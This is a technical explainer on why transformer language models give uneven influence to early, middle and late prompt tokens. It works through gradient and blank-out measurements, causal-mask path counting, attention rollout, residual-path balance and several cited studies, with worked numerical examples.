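3. Compute the influence of every list position with one backward pass per prompt.
4. Average the scores at each position and divide by their sum.
5. Repeat a sample of the prompts with blank-out, using more than one filler, and compare the profiles.

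Ordinary prose stops making sense when it is rotated, so Herasimchyk and colleagues instead average over 1,000 passages of web text, each 256 tokens long. Averaging evens out the peculiarities of individual passages, but not systematic patterns such as a tendency for texts to open with a title.

They also compared the gradient profile with the blank-out profile on ten models. The distance between the two averaged 0.06 and ranged from 0.03 to 0.10. This distance is the amount of influence that would have to move to turn one profile into the other, multiplied by how far it would have to move as a fraction of the prompt. Blank-out used the logit, which does not contain the factor p(1 − p), so the agreement is some evidence that the extra weight this factor gives to uncertain predictions did not change the gradient profile's overall shape much.

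It is weaker evidence about the two ends. A distance of 0.06 could mean that all the influence sits 15 places later in one profile than in the other, or that 6 per cent of it has moved from the first token to the last. If influence were spread evenly over 256 tokens, each would have only 0.4 per cent, so two profiles can be this close and still disagree about which end matters more.

Dividing by the sum also discards the overall level, so the profile would stay the same if every position lost 99 per cent of its influence. A researcher who wants to know whether the last digit loses influence as the string grows needs the raw scores, because adding tokens can shrink the digit's share even when its raw score stays the same.

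The ideal profile also depends on the question in the prompt. If the user asks for the last digit, the answer should depend on that digit and no other, so the ideal profile over the string is a single spike at the end, and a flat profile would be a sign of failure.

### What the measurements can support

| Method | Runs for 300 positions | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
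| Gradient | one forward, one backward | how much a tiny change at this position can move the target | what happens when another token takes its place |
| Integrated gradients | 20 to 300 of each | this position's part in the difference from a given baseline | whether another baseline or path would divide it the same way |
| Blank-out | 301 forward | the effect of one replacement with everything else in place | what the token does jointly with others |
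| Activation patching | about 300 forward per layer | where the model uses a difference between two prompts | what it does with other prompts |

Blank-out is the only method that works without access to the network's internals. An outsider could, for instance, swap a word in a prompt to Gemini 1.5. If the service returned only answers, however, they would see an effect only when the answer changed.

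None of the four methods measures how often the model is right. Suppose the last 0 in a prompt adds 5 to one model's margin for "0" and the rest of the prompt subtracts 6. The margin is −1, so the model answers "1". In a second model, the last 0 adds 0.5 and the rest subtracts 0.3, so the margin is 0.2 and the model correctly answers "0". The digit has ten times as much effect in the model that gets the answer wrong. Gradient lengths and absolute changes also drop the sign, so a token that pushes the model towards the wrong answer can score as high as one that pushes it towards the right one.

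Conversely, a model that always gives the same answer can be right on every prompt of an unbalanced test, even though no digit influences that answer. Herasimchyk and colleagues leave it to future work to test whether real models retrieve best from the positions with the most influence.

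## Why does the causal mask give early tokens more routes to the output?

Information in a decoder-only transformer never moves to an earlier position, so information from a token at the start of the prompt can reach the final position by many routes, while information from the last token can only stay where it is. Barbero and colleagues used this difference to derive an upper bound on each token's influence. Wu and colleagues proved that in an attention-only network, the first token eventually accounts for all the influence on the output. Both results hold for simplified networks, and neither implies that a trained model will copy the first digit of a string better than the last.

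### Counting the routes

Take a prompt of five tokens and a network of three layers. A path lists the position of a piece of information at the input and after each layer, and it has to end at position 5. Token 4 has three paths:

- 4 → 4 → 4 → 5
- 4 → 4 → 5 → 5
- 4 → 5 → 5 → 5

Token 5 has only the path 5 → 5 → 5 → 5. Tokens 3, 2 and 1 have 6, 10 and 15 paths. In general, the number of paths from position i to position n through L layers is

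(n − i + L − 1)! / ((n − i)! × (L − 1)!)

Token 1 has 6! / (4! × 2!) = 15 paths to the output. With a single layer, every token has exactly one path, so the asymmetry appears only when layers are stacked.

### From one layer to a bound on influence

The path counts matter because the derivative of the output with respect to an input token is a sum with one term per path. Barbero and colleagues write out one layer with its normalisation steps, using ψ for the small network that processes each position:

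u(i) = x(i) + A(i, 1) × norm(x(1)) + … + A(i, i) × norm(x(i))

new x(i) = u(i) + ψ(norm(u(i)))

The four-step derivation relies on two simplifying assumptions: the attention weights stay fixed when the input changes, and each normalisation step only divides by a constant β.

1. Shift the vector at position j by a small amount δ. Attention changes u(i) by A(i, j)/β₁ × δ, and if i = j, the residual path adds δ itself. Call the combined factor B(i, j), which is A(i, j)/β₁ for different positions and A(i, i)/β₁ + 1 for the same position.
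2. The small network can stretch a change by at most some factor σ. With its normalisation and its own residual path, it multiplies the length of the change by at most 1 + σ/β₂.
3. Apply the chain rule through all the layers. This multiplies the factors along each path and adds up the paths. B(i, j) is zero whenever j comes after i, because of the causal mask, so only paths that never move backwards remain.
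4. The length of a sum is at most the sum of the lengths, and the final normalisation divides by β₃.

For three layers the result is

‖∂y/∂x(i)‖ ≤ C × sum over all i ≤ k₁ ≤ k₂ ≤ n of B₃(n, k₂) × B₂(k₂, k₁) × B₁(k₁, i)

where the subscript of B is the layer and C = (1 + σ/β₂)³ / β₃. Each further layer adds one more intermediate position and one more factor. (The formula printed in the paper has one intermediate position too many, but the matrix product in its appendix agrees with this version.)

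*Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (Lee, 2025) describes similar bounds for graph neural networks, in which powers of the matrix of connections limit a node's sensitivity. Distant nodes usually have less influence in those networks because their information has to pass through many others. In a causal transformer, every earlier token is one step away from the final position, so the tokens in between add routes without blocking the direct one.

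The formula assumes fixed attention, but in a real model, changing a token also changes its key, and therefore how much attention later positions give it. Suppose a head gives a digit half of its attention, the digit's value is 10, and the values of all other tokens are 0. A small change raises both the digit's value and its attention score by 0.01. The higher value raises the output by 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005. The higher score raises the attention weight by about 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.0025, which raises the output by about 10 × 0.0025 = 0.025. The formula covers only the first effect, which is five times smaller than the second in this example.

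Barbero and colleagues point out that the same derivation would work without the two assumptions, but the result would be more complicated. The simple formula, however, does not bound the derivative of a real model. Chowdhury (2026) argues in *Lost in the Middle at Birth* that the effect the formula leaves out vanishes in an untrained network and that training makes use of it. This effect should matter most in retrieval, where a head finds its target by comparing a query with keys.

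### Attention rollout

Leaving out the constants, what remains is a way of tracing attention through several layers. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, introduced this as attention rollout. They treat each attention weight as the proportion of information that passes from one position to another, multiply the weights along each path, and add up the paths. Multiplying the layers' attention matrices does all of this at once:

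R = A_L × … × A₂ × A₁

The entry R(n, i) is input position i's share of the output at the final position, and these shares sum to 1. Abnar and Zuidema averaged the heads in each layer and included the residual path by replacing each matrix A with half of A plus half of the identity matrix. The examples below omit the residual path to isolate the effect of the mask.

If every position spreads its attention evenly over the tokens it can attend to, A(i, j) = 1/i, and the five-token example gives these shares:

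| Input position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paths | 15 | 10 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Share of the output | 0.668 | 0.211 | 0.083 | 0.031 | 0.008 |
| Average per path | 0.045 | 0.021 | 0.014 | 0.010 | 0.008 |

The three paths of token 4, in the order listed above, have weights of 1/4 × 1/4 × 1/5 = 0.0125, 1/4 × 1/5 × 1/5 = 0.01 and 1/5 × 1/5 × 1/5 = 0.008, which add up to 0.0305.

Token 1 has 15 times as many paths as token 5 but 83 times its share of the output, so the number of paths explains only part of the gap, and their weights explain the rest. Position 1 can attend only to itself, so it keeps all of its own content at each layer, whereas position 5 keeps a fifth. The single path 1 → 1 → 1 → 5 has a weight of 1 × 1 × 1/5 = 0.2, which is 25 times the weight of token 5's only path.

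Other attention weights can reverse the order. If position 5 gives itself 0.9 of its attention at every layer, its one path has a weight of 0.9³ = 0.729, and the 34 paths from the other tokens share the remaining 0.271.

Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a six-layer transformer without a causal mask that predicted whether a verb should be singular or plural. They ranked the input tokens by how much the prediction changed when they blanked out each one. The rank correlation with this ordering was 0.71 for rollout and 0.29 for the last layer's raw attention. On a pretrained sentiment classifier, rollout's correlation with gradients was only 0.13, so its success on the first task doesn't carry over to all models.

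"Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers" warns that the mask in a decoder would bias rollout towards the initial tokens, and recommends correcting for this first. Later theories interpret the same bias as a real property of the network. Rollout would show the bias in either case, so determining which view is right requires an independent measurement of influence, such as gradients or deletion.

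### The same calculation for 300 digits

The digit experiment used longer prompts. Assume 5 tokens of introduction, 300 digits and 30 tokens for the question, so that n = 335, the first digit is at position 6 and the last digit at position 305. With two layers of uniform attention, the share of position i is

R(n, i) = (1/n) × (1/i + 1/(i + 1) + … + 1/n)

For the first digit, the sum in brackets runs from 1/6 to 1/335 and equals 4.11, giving a share of 1.23 per cent. For the last digit, it runs from 1/305 to 1/335 and equals 0.097, giving a share of 0.029 per cent. The first digit has 42 times the share of the last, although it has only 11 times as many paths (330 versus 31).

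Chowdhury derives an exact formula for any number of such layers and an approximation for long prompts. For two layers, the approximate share is proportional to the logarithm of n/i, which gives a ratio of 43 here.

| Layers | First token of the prompt | First digit | Last digit | First digit ÷ last digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30% | 0.30% | 0.30% | 1 |
| 2 | 1.9% | 1.2% | 0.029% | 42 |
| 3 | 6.3% | 2.5% | 0.0014% | about 1,760 |

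Adding layers doesn't necessarily make the first digit much easier to copy. The first digit is the sixth token of the prompt, so the tokens before it have more routes to the output than it does, just as it has more than the last digit. After 24 uniform layers, the first word of the prompt would contribute more than 99.99 per cent of the output and the first digit less than a hundred-millionth, so the network couldn't copy either digit.

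With uniform attention, the question would also have a small share. Even with two layers, its 30 tokens together have 0.43 per cent, compared with 7.6 per cent for the five introductory tokens. A model that uses its instructions at all must therefore have learned a very different pattern of attention. Uniform attention is still a useful baseline because attention is close to uniform in an untrained network, where queries and keys are unrelated.

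### The collapse onto the first token

Wu and colleagues prove that the first token's rollout share tends to 1 at every position as the number of layers grows, even when attention is not uniform. Their proof assumes a network with one attention head per layer, no residual paths and no small network ψ. It also assumes that the query and key matrices stay bounded, as does the product of the value matrices.

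A random walk starts at the final position in the last layer and moves back one layer per step, going from position i to position j with probability A(i, j). The probability that it ends at a given input position is that position's rollout share. The assumptions bound the attention scores, so every permitted attention weight is at least some positive number ε. At each step, the walk therefore has a probability of at least ε of moving to position 1, and the causal mask keeps it there once it arrives. After L layers, the probability that it is anywhere else is at most (1 − ε)^L, which tends to zero as L grows.

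A later token's share of the output shrinks faster with depth. At each layer, a walk at position j or later can step to any of the j − 1 positions before j, each with probability at least ε, and the mask prevents it from returning. Position j's share is therefore at most (1 − (j − 1)ε)^L. Wu and colleagues prove a bound of the same form.

The strength of this guarantee at a realistic depth depends on ε. If some weights in a trained model are as small as one in a million, the theorem caps the last digit's share after 24 layers at (1 − 304/1,000,000)^24 = 0.993, which rules out almost nothing. The theorem describes what happens eventually as depth grows, and trained models may be far from that point. The attention-only account also fits real models poorly. In 30 combinations of model and dataset, Herasimchyk and colleagues reduced the mismatch with measured influence by about 85 per cent when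 they included residual paths with a suitable weight.

### Sliding windows, prefixes and distance penalties

Some models restrict attention to a sliding window, so each position attends only to itself and the w − 1 positions before it. Wu and colleagues prove that the first token still comes to dominate as layers are added, only more slowly. In a shallow model, however, the first token can have no influence. With five tokens, three layers and a window of two, uniform attention gives the five positions shares of 0, 0.125, 0.375, 0.375 and 0.125. The first token's share is zero because information can move only one position per layer, so it needs four layers to get from the first position to the last. The first token's share reaches one half at seven layers.

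With a 32-token attention window, information from the first token of the 335-token prompt would not reach the final position until the eleventh layer. The model's depth relative to its window size therefore determines whether the mask favours early or late tokens.

A prefix mask lets the first K tokens attend to one another in both directions, while later tokens follow the usual causal rule. As layers are added, the output comes to depend only on the K prefix tokens, and each keeps a share of the influence above some fixed positive level. If the introduction and the digits formed the prefix, neither the first digit nor the last would lose all its influence with depth. The collapse onto a single token therefore results from the strictly causal mask, not from stacking attention layers alone.

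More distant tokens have more paths to the output, but ALiBi's distance penalty gives each of those paths a lower weight. Wu and colleagues find that, with a penalty of m per token, a token's share is roughly proportional to its number of paths times exp(−m × distance). This product is largest at a distance of about (L − 1)/(exp(m) − 1). For 24 layers and ALiBi's steepest slope of 1/2, that distance is about 35 tokens, which falls near the end of the digit string in the example prompt. For the gentlest slope of 1/256, it is about 5,900 tokens, far more than the prompt contains, so the share rises all the way to the start. The formula covers only one slope at a time, but real ALiBi models combine heads with different slopes.

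### Does training remove the preference?

Wu and colleagues also trained small networks to see whether the preference persists when attention can adapt during training. Each input consisted of eight labeled items followed by a query item, whose label the network had to predict from a matching item among the eight. The networks had one attention head per layer and a small classifier on top. In the first experiment, the matching item was equally likely to be in any position, so the training data did not favor any position.

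The test used items from classes the networks had never seen. The same item appeared in two places with different labels, and the researchers measured accuracy twice, first counting one label as correct and then the other. The difference in accuracy shows which place's label the network outputs more often. The researchers ran 10,000 sequences for each arrangement and averaged the results over five training runs.

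Deeper networks preferred earlier positions more strongly, whether they used RoPE, a distance penalty or no positional encoding. Both encodings reduced the preference, but the distance penalty, with a steep slope of 0.8, did so much more than RoPE. The gap between the middle and last positions was smaller than the gaps involving the first. These results are better evidence that the mask has an effect than the theorem alone, because they come from trained networks of finite depth.

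However, the test measures a choice between two equally good matches, like asking what follows the first or the last k in a string where k occurs twice. A network with a strong preference in that case may still have no trouble finding an item that occurs only once.

In a second experiment, the answer in the training data was always in the first or last place, with equal probability. Two-layer networks with a causal mask and no positional encoding learned to favour only the first place. With RoPE or an absolute encoding, they learned to favour both ends and did worse in the middle. This dip did not appear when the training data favoured only one place or none. So the mask makes an early preference easy to learn, but even a two-layer network can learn a late one if it has positional information and the training data favour late answers.

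### What an upper bound leaves open

An upper bound on influence can't alone explain why Gemini copied the first digit better than the last, although Barbero and colleagues write that theirs does. Such a bound limits how large the influence can be but doesn't guarantee any. If one path changes the output by +3 and another by −3, the total change is 0, but the bound adds the magnitudes and allows 6. More paths therefore raise the bound for the first digit without necessarily raising its influence.

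The upper bound for the last digit may also be too high to matter. The constant C contains a factor of 1 + σ/β₂ for each layer. If that factor is 2, 24 layers multiply the bound by about 17 million. The bound is then restrictive only if the final normalisation divides it by a similarly large number.

The difference between a ceiling and an actual value also affects their result for very deep networks, Proposition 5.2. It states that as the number of layers grows, the derivative of the output tends to 1 for the first token and to 0 for every other token. The proof sets β₁, β₂ and σ to 1, uses the same attention weights at every layer, and assumes that each position after the first gives weight to at least two tokens. A layer can then amplify a change by a factor of up to 4, and the proof assumes that the final normalisation divides by exactly 4 for every layer. With these choices the bound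 becomes

‖∂y/∂x(i)‖ ≤ entry (n, i) of (½A + ½I)^L

where I is the identity matrix. This is Abnar and Zuidema's rollout with its half-and-half residual path. As L grows, the entry tends to 1 for the first token and to 0 for the others.

For the other tokens this proves the claim, because a length can't be negative and its upper bound tends to zero. For the first token it proves only that the influence is at most 1. A counterexample that satisfies every assumption is a small network that returns the negative of its input, ψ(u) = −u. It never enlarges a change in its input, so σ = 1, but each layer outputs u − u = 0. The final output is therefore the same for every prompt, and the first token has no influence either. Barbero and colleagues treat the proposition as a limiting case and write that many mechanisms prevent it in practice.

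They also use the bound to explain why the hint and alternating digits improved Gemini's answers. Both changes can alter the attention weights in the bound. But the bound uses whatever weights the model computes, so it would have been equally compatible with a hint that made no difference. Explaining the improvement would require showing that the hint increased the weight of the paths from the last digit, and the experiment did not measure attention in Gemini.

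Attention in trained networks departs from the uniform case. Chowdhury compared an untrained Qwen2-0.5B, which has 24 layers, with the pretrained version on sequences of 2,048 tokens. Sensitivity varied smoothly with position in the untrained network but had sharp local peaks in the pretrained one. When the input consisted of 300-token excerpts from different documents, the peaks lined up with the boundaries between excerpts. Training had directed influence towards particular content, an effect that counting paths cannot predict.

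### Indirect paths and the "runway"

A position can control how much it attends to a token directly, but it has much less control over the information from that token that reaches it through other tokens. Lee and Clark call the set of indirect paths between two tokens their "runway" in *On the Runway Cascade of Transformers for Language Modeling* (2026).

With two layers of uniform causal attention over five tokens, token 1 has a share of 0.457 in the output at position 5, including 0.217 that arrives indirectly through tokens 2, 3 and 4. If position 5 stops attending to token 1 in both layers and spreads its attention evenly over the other four tokens, token 1's share falls only to 0.271, because positions 2, 3 and 4 already contain some of its content after the first layer.

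Lee and Clark assume fixed attention, as Barbero and colleagues do, and use the same kind of product to bound the influence between any two positions and any two layers. They also argue that attention cannot filter out whatever the tokens have in common. Suppose the indirect paths have added the same vector c to every token. For any given query, this shifts all the attention scores by the same amount, so the softmax weights do not change. Because those weights sum to 1, the weighted sum of the tokens still contains c in full. Lee and Clark call the resulting build-up of this shared component a runway cascade.

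The algebra is sound, but it doesn't show that the common part came from indirect paths or is harmful. The common part could be useful information, such as the language or topic of the text.

Their remedy, runway-aware rewiring, lowers the attention weights of tokens that the preceding position seems to already represent. It works as follows for position i.

1. Take the value vectors of one existing attention head and compute the dot product of the vector at position i − 1 with the vector at each earlier position j.
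2. Turn each dot product into a number r between 0 and 1. A high r is supposed to mean that token j is already well represented along the runway.
3. Multiply the attention weight of token j by 1 − r.
4. Rescale the weights so that they sum to 1 again.

If the weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the first token's factor is 0.2 while the others are 1, the products are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.2, which rescale to 0.17, 0.5 and 0.33. The method adds no parameters. The published pseudocode exempts the current token, the one before it and the first token of the sequence, so the rewiring never directly reduces attention to the first token, which dominates in the collapse theorem.

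Lee and Clark trained standard and rewired models with 50 to 750 million parameters on 20 billion tokens of web text. At the training length of 1,024 tokens, rewiring helped only slightly, lowering the largest model's validation loss from 2.905 to 2.894. The gains were larger on longer inputs. In one test, 450-million-parameter models had to repeat a five-digit passkey hidden in ordinary text. At 1,280 tokens, the standard model succeeded less than 20 per cent of the time and the rewired one more than 60 per cent. On full-length books, rewiring's advantage in loss grew from 0.03 at the training length to 0.24 at twice that length.

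They also placed the passkey at different depths in a text of 1,216 tokens. The standard model did worst in the middle, while the rewired model did better at every depth and had no dip in the middle. This result is the most relevant to position, but the inputs were almost a fifth longer than any in training, and there were ten trials per depth. The rewired model may just handle unfamiliar lengths better, and a model close to its maximum accuracy has little room for a dip.

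It is also unclear whether the method works for the reason Lee and Clark give. They checked one alternative explanation, that it merely favours nearby tokens, by comparing it with ALiBi. The rewired model had a lower loss, but the size of its advantage is uncertain because the reported loss for the smaller rewired model is 3.195 in this comparison and 3.238 in another. They also found that token vectors stayed more distinct in the early and middle layers, which fits their account. But lowering the weight of tokens that resemble the preceding one could help by reducing repetition in general, whether or not the repeated information travelled along indirect paths. Measuring each position's influence in both models, with gradients or by deleting tokens, would test their explanation more directly.

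The rewiring also reduced training throughput by 31 per cent and inference throughput by 10 per cent, in an implementation without the usual optimised attention code. The rewired model gained between 0.1 and 1.5 percentage points on four of five reasoning benchmarks, but lost 0.9 on the fifth, a set of easy science questions. Lee and Clark suggest that the method may suppress repetition that is useful for such questions.

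## What preserves the influence of the last token?

Each transformer layer adds its attention output to each token's existing vector, so the last token can keep its content even when attention gives more weight to other tokens. The attention-only theory leaves out this residual path and predicts that the last token's influence vanishes with depth. In trained models, some of that influence survives, and how much depends largely on the size of the attention outputs relative to the vectors they are added to.

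### The five-token example with a residual path

To include the residual path in a rollout, replace each attention matrix A with a weighted average of A and the identity matrix I:

R = (1 − λ) × I + λ × A

Setting λ to 1 gives the attention-only case, and Abnar and Zuidema's version of rollout sets it to 1/2. At each layer, the random walk from the output back to the input now stays in place with probability 1 − λ and follows the attention weights with probability λ.

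The table below gives each token's share of the output for five tokens, three layers and uniform attention. The bottom row adds a distance penalty that halves a token's attention for each position further back, as ALiBi does with a slope of 0.69.

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 | Token 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 1 | 0.668 | 0.211 | 0.083 | 0.031 | 0.008 |
| λ = 1/2 | 0.330 | 0.198 | 0.144 | 0.113 | 0.216 |
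| λ = 0.1 | 0.062 | 0.056 | 0.053 | 0.051 | 0.779 |
| λ = 1/2 with distance penalty | 0.078 | 0.106 | 0.155 | 0.225 | 0.436 |

At λ = 1/2, the last token has more influence than any of the three middle tokens but still less than the first, so the profile is now U-shaped. The last token's one path retains 0.5 + 0.5 × 1/5 = 0.6 of its content at each layer, which leaves 0.6³ = 0.216 after three layers. At λ = 0.1, the last token has more than three quarters of the influence. With the distance penalty, the U disappears again, and the shares rise from the first token to the last.

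### Why the residual path favours the end

Through the residual path, every token keeps some of its own content, whatever its position. This favours the last token only because the model predicts the next token from the final position. If the output were an average over all positions, the residual path would favour none of them.

The residual path passes any preference for late tokens at the output back through the layers, but it does not create one. *An Adjoint-Sensitivity Framework for Lost-in-the-Middle Phenomena in Causal Residual Transformers* (Huan and Yuan, 2026) shows this with a network that has only residual paths and a training loss that counts every position equally. The gradient at the input is then the same as at the output, and the influence profile is flat.

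One analysis treats the layers as small steps of a continuous process and follows the gradient backwards through it. It measures the influence of each input position by the squared length of the gradient there, averaged over the data and scaled to a fixed total. Because of the squaring, a token with twice the gradient gets four times the influence. The analysis splits the gradient into three parts, which arrive along the residual path, through attention from later positions, and through the processing at the token's own position. It then proves conditions under which both ends have more influence than the middle.

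Those conditions have to restrict how the parts combine, because gradients can cancel. Suppose the residual part is 1, 1/2 and 1 at the start, middle and end of the prompt, and the attention part is −1, 1/2 and −1. Each part alone gives a U-shaped profile of 1, 1/4 and 1 after squaring. But the two parts add up to 0, 1 and 0, so all the influence is in the middle. In another of the paper's examples, an attention layer has a causal mask but its value matrix is zero. Attention then carries no information, so the mask produces no preference for early tokens.

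A U shape does not have to appear even when nothing cancels. Herasimchyk and colleagues give an example with three positions, in which position 3 gives 98 per cent of its attention to position 2, and position 2 gives 99 per cent to itself. After many thin layers whose λ values add up to 2, the tokens at positions 1, 2 and 3 have shares of 0.02, 0.84 and 0.14. This is because the random walk, traced back from the output, moves from the last position to the middle one and mostly stays there.

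### Three forces

Under an extra condition on attention, Herasimchyk and colleagues prove three statements about how the rollout shifts.

- **Causal mask.** Adding a layer never lowers the combined share of the first k tokens, for any k, so depth moves influence towards the start.
- **Residual path.** Lowering λ in any layer never raises the combined share of the first k tokens, so a stronger residual path moves influence towards the end.
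- **Positional encoding.** An encoding that adds more to the scores of nearer tokens also moves influence towards the end. ALiBi qualifies, but RoPE does not automatically do so.

The condition is that later positions attend, on the whole, to later tokens. More precisely, the total attention that a position gives to the first k tokens must not increase at later positions. Under uniform attention, which satisfies this condition, position 10 gives the first five tokens half of its attention and position 20 gives them a quarter. In attention averaged over many texts, violations are rare and small, occurring in 0.42 per cent of the comparisons for the RoPE models and at most one per million for the ALiBi models.

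A single retrieval can easily violate the condition. When a user asks for the first digit of a string, a head may attend almost entirely to that digit from the final position but not from earlier ones. The three statements therefore describe the average flow of information better than they describe how a model handles a particular question.

### How to measure λ in a trained model

A trained transformer has no setting called λ. A layer adds an attention output a to the old vectors r, and λ has to express how much of the result is due to a. Herasimchyk and colleagues compare lengths, taken over all positions and all numbers in the vectors together. If attention came first, it would raise the total length from 0 to ‖a‖. If it came second, it would change the length from ‖r‖ to ‖r + a‖. They average the two contributions and divide by the final length:

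λ = (‖r + a‖ + ‖a‖ − ‖r‖) / (2‖r + a‖)

This is a Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among contributors. Suppose r has length 10 and a has length 2.

| Direction of a | Length of r + a | λ |
|---|---|---|
| same as r | 12 | 0.17 |
| at right angles to r | 10.2 | 0.11 |
| opposite to r | 8 | 0 |

A simpler formula, ‖a‖ / (‖r‖ + ‖a‖), would give 0.17 in all three cases. The Shapley version accounts for whether attention reinforces or cancels r, but it still reduces a complicated update to one number per layer. In the last row of the table, for instance, the attention output points against r and changes the vectors, but it gets zero weight.

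The rollout also requires attention weights. For ALiBi models, Herasimchyk and colleagues set the text-dependent part of every attention score to zero, leaving only the mask and the distance penalties. This is impossible for RoPE because it encodes position by rotating the queries and keys, so removing their content also removes the positional signal. For RoPE models, they instead measure how much each token's value contributes to the attention output and average this over the texts. The RoPE predictions therefore include trained attention patterns, while the λ's are the only trained values in the ALiBi predictions.

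### When the influence collapses anyway

A residual path alone does not prevent the collapse onto the first token. If λ is fixed at any positive value, the walk eventually takes enough attention steps to reach position 1, where the mask keeps it. Herasimchyk and colleagues assume, as in the attention-only theorem, that every permitted attention weight stays above some positive number. They prove that the first token's share tends to 1 if the sum of the λ's over all layers is infinite, and that every token keeps a positive share of the output at its own position if the sum is finite.

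Suppose λ is 1/4 in the first layer, 1/9 in the second, 1/16 in the third, and so on. The sum of these values is finite, and the product of the factors 1 − λ never falls below 1/2, so the last token keeps at least half of the influence however many layers follow. If λ is instead 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the sum is infinite, and the path that skips attention in every layer has weight 1/(L + 1) after L layers. This weight is 0.04 after 24 layers and tends to zero as the number of layers grows.

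Wu and colleagues left open why deep models do not show the collapse that the attention-only theory predicts. The theorem answers this only in principle. A real model has a finite number of layers, and any finite list of λ's has a finite sum, so no measurement can place a model on one side of the dichotomy. The size of the sum is more useful, because when each λ is small, the residual-only path has a weight of roughly exp(−sum). For 24 layers with λ = 0.1, the sum is 2.4 and exp(−2.4) is about 0.09, close to the exact weight of 0.08.

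### How well the prediction fits

Herasimchyk and colleagues compared three rollouts with measured gradient influence in five ALiBi models and five RoPE models, each on three text collections, for a total of 30 settings. The models had 3 to 176 billion parameters and 28 to 80 layers. The distance below is again the amount of influence that would have to move, multiplied by how far it would have to move as a fraction of the prompt's length.

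| Rollout | Mean distance to gradient influence |
|---|---|
| no residual path (λ = 1) | 0.62 |
| fixed residual path (λ = 1/2) | 0.60 |
| measured λ for each layer | 0.09 |

The version with measured λ was closest in all 30 settings. Its distance ranged from 0.02 for MPT-30B and Falcon-7B in their best settings to 0.19 for MPT-7B in its worst. The predicted and measured profiles were broad and often U-shaped. The three rollouts ranked in the same order when blank-out replaced gradients.

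The fixed residual path does little to preserve the last token's influence because these models are deep. At λ = 1/2 and 28 layers, the walk takes 14 attention steps on average, and the chance that it takes none is less than one in 200 million.

Both baselines are easy to beat, however. The attention-only rollout puts nearly all the influence on the first token, so its distance from the measured profile is roughly the average position of the measured influence. A distance of 0.62 means that the influence is, on average, about 62 per cent of the way through the prompt. A flat profile is between 0.12 and 0.26 away from any profile with that average, so it would also beat both baselines by a wide margin. Measured λ does better than a flat profile on average, but the improvement is much smaller than its 85 per cent improvement over the baselines. Herasimchyk and colleagues do not report a comparison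 with a flat profile.

The choice of formula for λ also affects accuracy. On one of the text collections, the simpler ratio of lengths gave a mean distance of 0.24, against 0.10 for the Shapley version. For Qwen2.5-72B, the distances were 0.48 and 0.12. The simpler formula did better, however, for three of the ALiBi models. Herasimchyk and colleagues fitted no parameters to the influence profiles, but the method still has some freedom because its accuracy depends so much on how λ is defined.

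On prompts of 2,048 tokens, measured λ again did best for all ten models. The fixed residual path was almost as good for some of the shallower ALiBi models. For BLOOM-7B1, the distance was 0.15 with the fixed path and 0.14 with measured λ. ALiBi's distance penalties limit how far information moves in one layer, so 30 layers cause less collapse in a long prompt than in a short one.

### Changing the balance

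Herasimchyk and colleagues tested more directly whether the balance between attention and the residual path causes the shape, which a fit between two profiles does not show. They multiplied every attention output by 0.8 or 1.2 in six models and left the residual path unchanged. They predicted the effect from measurements on the unmodified models. Weaker attention should lower the share of the first 26 positions and raise that of the last 26, and stronger attention should do the opposite.

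All 24 changes went in the predicted direction, although four of the confidence intervals included zero. The changes were usually smaller than predicted, sometimes much smaller. With attention at 0.8, the last 26 positions of Qwen3-8B gained 2.3 percentage points instead of the predicted 7.0, and those of Falcon-7B gained 0.2 instead of 6.0. The prediction keeps the attention patterns fixed, but in the real network a weaker attention output changes the vectors that later layers use to compute their own attention.

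The 24 comparisons come from six models and are closer to six independent tests than to 24. Shares sum to 1, so a gain at one end makes a loss at the other more likely, and the factors 0.8 and 1.2 test nearly the same thing in opposite directions. The comparisons are still the best evidence in this work that the balance affects influence in trained models, because they come from an intervention. The intervention was mild enough to leave the top prediction unchanged on 83 to 94 per cent of prompts.

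### The profile before training

Chowdhury studies networks with random weights, so training cannot have shaped the profile. Attention in these networks is close to uniform, and RoPE changes nothing on average, because rotating a random vector produces an equally random vector.

For a long prompt, position can be written as a fraction x = i/n, and influence as a density that equals 1 everywhere if all tokens have the same share. Without residual paths, L layers of uniform attention give

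density(x) = (ln(1/x))^(L−1) / (L−1)!

With one layer, the density of influence is flat. With two, it is ln(1/x), which rises without limit towards the start. Each further layer adds another factor of ln(1/x), concentrating the influence more on the earliest tokens.

With residual paths, the number of attention steps r that the walk takes in L layers follows a binomial distribution. The density is the sum of the formula above over r = 1 to L, weighted by the probability of each r. When r = 0, the walk never leaves the final position, which adds a spike of size (1 − λ)^L at the last token.

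Chowdhury describes this spike as order one. That holds as the prompt gets longer, because (1 − λ)^L does not depend on n, but it fails as the network gets deeper. With 24 layers, the spike is 0.08 at λ = 0.1 and 0.00000006 at λ = 0.5. The table gives values from the exact version of the formula for a 335-token prompt like the one for Gemini's digit task, with the first digit at position 6 and the last at position 305.

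| Position | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| First token of the prompt | 6.7% | 91% |
| First digit | 1.7% | 0.31% |
| Last digit | 0.07% | 0.000001% |
| Final token of the prompt | 8.0% | 0.000006% |

At λ = 0.1, the tokens at both ends of the prompt have well above an even share of the influence, which would be 0.30 per cent. At λ = 0.5, the first token has almost all the influence, but the final token still has about six times the share of the last digit. Chowdhury plots the profiles on a logarithmic scale, where a spike at the end would be visible in both cases.

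The formula also contradicts the claim in the paper's abstract that the middle is a "dead zone" of order 1/(L−1)!, which describes a network without residual paths. With λ = 0.1 and 24 layers, the density halfway through the prompt is 0.46, where an even share would be 1. Chowdhury acknowledges elsewhere in the paper that paths which skip some layers raise the density in the middle. The density keeps falling until the second-to-last token, so the lowest point is there rather than in the middle, and the right arm of the U is one token wide.

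### Tests on Qwen2

Chowdhury tested the formula on a randomly initialised Qwen2-0.5B with 24 layers and 2,048 tokens. Predicted and measured influence had a rank correlation of 0.99, and the distance between their profiles was 0.02. Removing RoPE left the ranking of positions by influence almost unchanged, with a correlation of 0.99 between the models with and without it. Untrained GPT-2 models, which use a different positional encoding, had influence profiles with a similar shape.

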